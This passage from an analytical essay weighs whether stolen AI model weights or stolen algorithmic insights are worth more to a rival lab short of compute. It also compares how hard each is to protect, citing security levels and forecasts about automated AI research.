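So far, a model's weights have given whoever holds them a finished product, while insights have helped labs build new models. The weights of a model that could do AI research by itself would do both. Aschenbrenner wrote in *Situational Awareness* that the scenario that worried him most was China stealing such a model just as AI began to improve itself rapidly. He argued that China could then automate its own research, even from far behind, and erase the American lead.

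A rival's lag would no longer limit the value of stealing a model's weights if the model sped up AI research. Banerjee uses the example of an unreleased model that speeds up its developer's research fivefold. Each month, the developer would do what used to take five months, so a rival without the model would fall another four months behind. Stealing the weights would close the existing gap and stop it from growing.

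A lab with few chips would still get less from the theft than Aschenbrenner's scenario suggests. It could run fewer copies of the automated researcher, and those copies would have fewer chips for testing their ideas. The shortage matters more if the model relies on heavy reasoning. Ord points out that if a model needs 100 times as much inference to reach a certain ability, its owner can run it on only 1% as many tasks at once. With a tenth of the leader's computing power, the lab would probably get much less than a fivefold speed-up. It might still gain more than from any other theft, because the model could also suggest which experiments to run on its limited chips.

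In a fictional scenario, Dean assumes that China steals the leading American company's weights in early 2027, when China is about six months behind. The scenario is not evidence that a theft is likely, but it does show that forecasters who expect AI to speed up research also expect weights to become worth stealing even when the lag is short.

### Insights and weights compared

Which of the two is worth more depends on what the lab lacks:

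| What the lab lacks | Value of a stolen insight | Value of stolen weights | Usually worth more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Low, because the lab struggles to make it work | High, because the model works even if the lab doesn't understand it | Weights |
| Training compute | Moderate, because each chip does more but the lab still has to train a model | High, because the developer has already paid for the training | Weights |
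| Inference compute | High if it makes models cheaper to run, otherwise low | Low for serving customers, high for private use | Insights, for a public service |
| Rivals' outputs | Higher than usual, because the lab has fewer hints to work from | High, because the model replaces the missing teacher | Weights |

The leading Chinese labs are skilled but short of both kinds of compute and, since the autumn of 2026, increasingly of American models' outputs. For most of the time since 2023, they could rent chips abroad and train on those outputs, which were fairly good substitutes for stolen weights. The November rule and the crackdown on distillation make both substitutes harder to get. If these measures work, they will slow the labs down but give them more reason to want the weights.

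The table compares stolen weights and stolen insights for a single model. Over several generations, insights are more useful, because the stolen model becomes outdated while the method may still work. But a lab that can't afford to train the next generation has no new model to apply the method to.

### Which is easier to protect

A company can keep weights in a few places, and hardly anyone needs to copy them. The RAND report on weights sets out five levels of security, and by the second level, the company stores weights only on servers, never on laptops. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say this restriction removes whole categories of risk. They doubt that a company could isolate its insights the same way, because researchers need them every day in code, documents and conversation. At the strictest level of protection for insights, staff might face travel restrictions and have to live on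 site.

Dean compares 1 kilobyte of important secrets with 2 terabytes of weights and says leaking the secrets takes about a million times less bandwidth, though the ratio between those figures is two billion. A person can also memorise a kilobyte, and Dean estimates that about 1,000 employees at a leading American company know enough to reproduce its secrets from memory.

Brundage concludes that companies should concentrate on protecting the weights of their most capable models, and expects that protecting most algorithmic secrets would cost too much. This seems sensible if the aim is to deny a rival something, since a company has a realistic chance of keeping its weights from being stolen. But according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, research suggests that AI data centres may not withstand the most capable attackers. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues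 (2026) asked experts to rank possible improvements by importance, and two ways of protecting weights with special hardware came fourth and eighth. Some of these researchers work for companies that sell AI security.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say a company has to secure its weights before it can fully secure its insights, because weights reveal part of a model's design. But they allow a company to prioritize one over the other. For example, it could protect its weights at the fourth of five security levels and its insights only at the second if it thinks an adversary is more likely to go after the weights.

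A thief, too, would get the most from having both the weights and the secrets. Brundage notes that secrets are valuable only because they help someone make better weights or use existing ones more effectively. Banerjee expects that anyone able to steal a company's weights would probably have taken many of its secrets as well. A lab with both could start from the stolen model, apply the company's own post-training methods and then use the other secrets to plan a successor, though it would still need the chips to train it.
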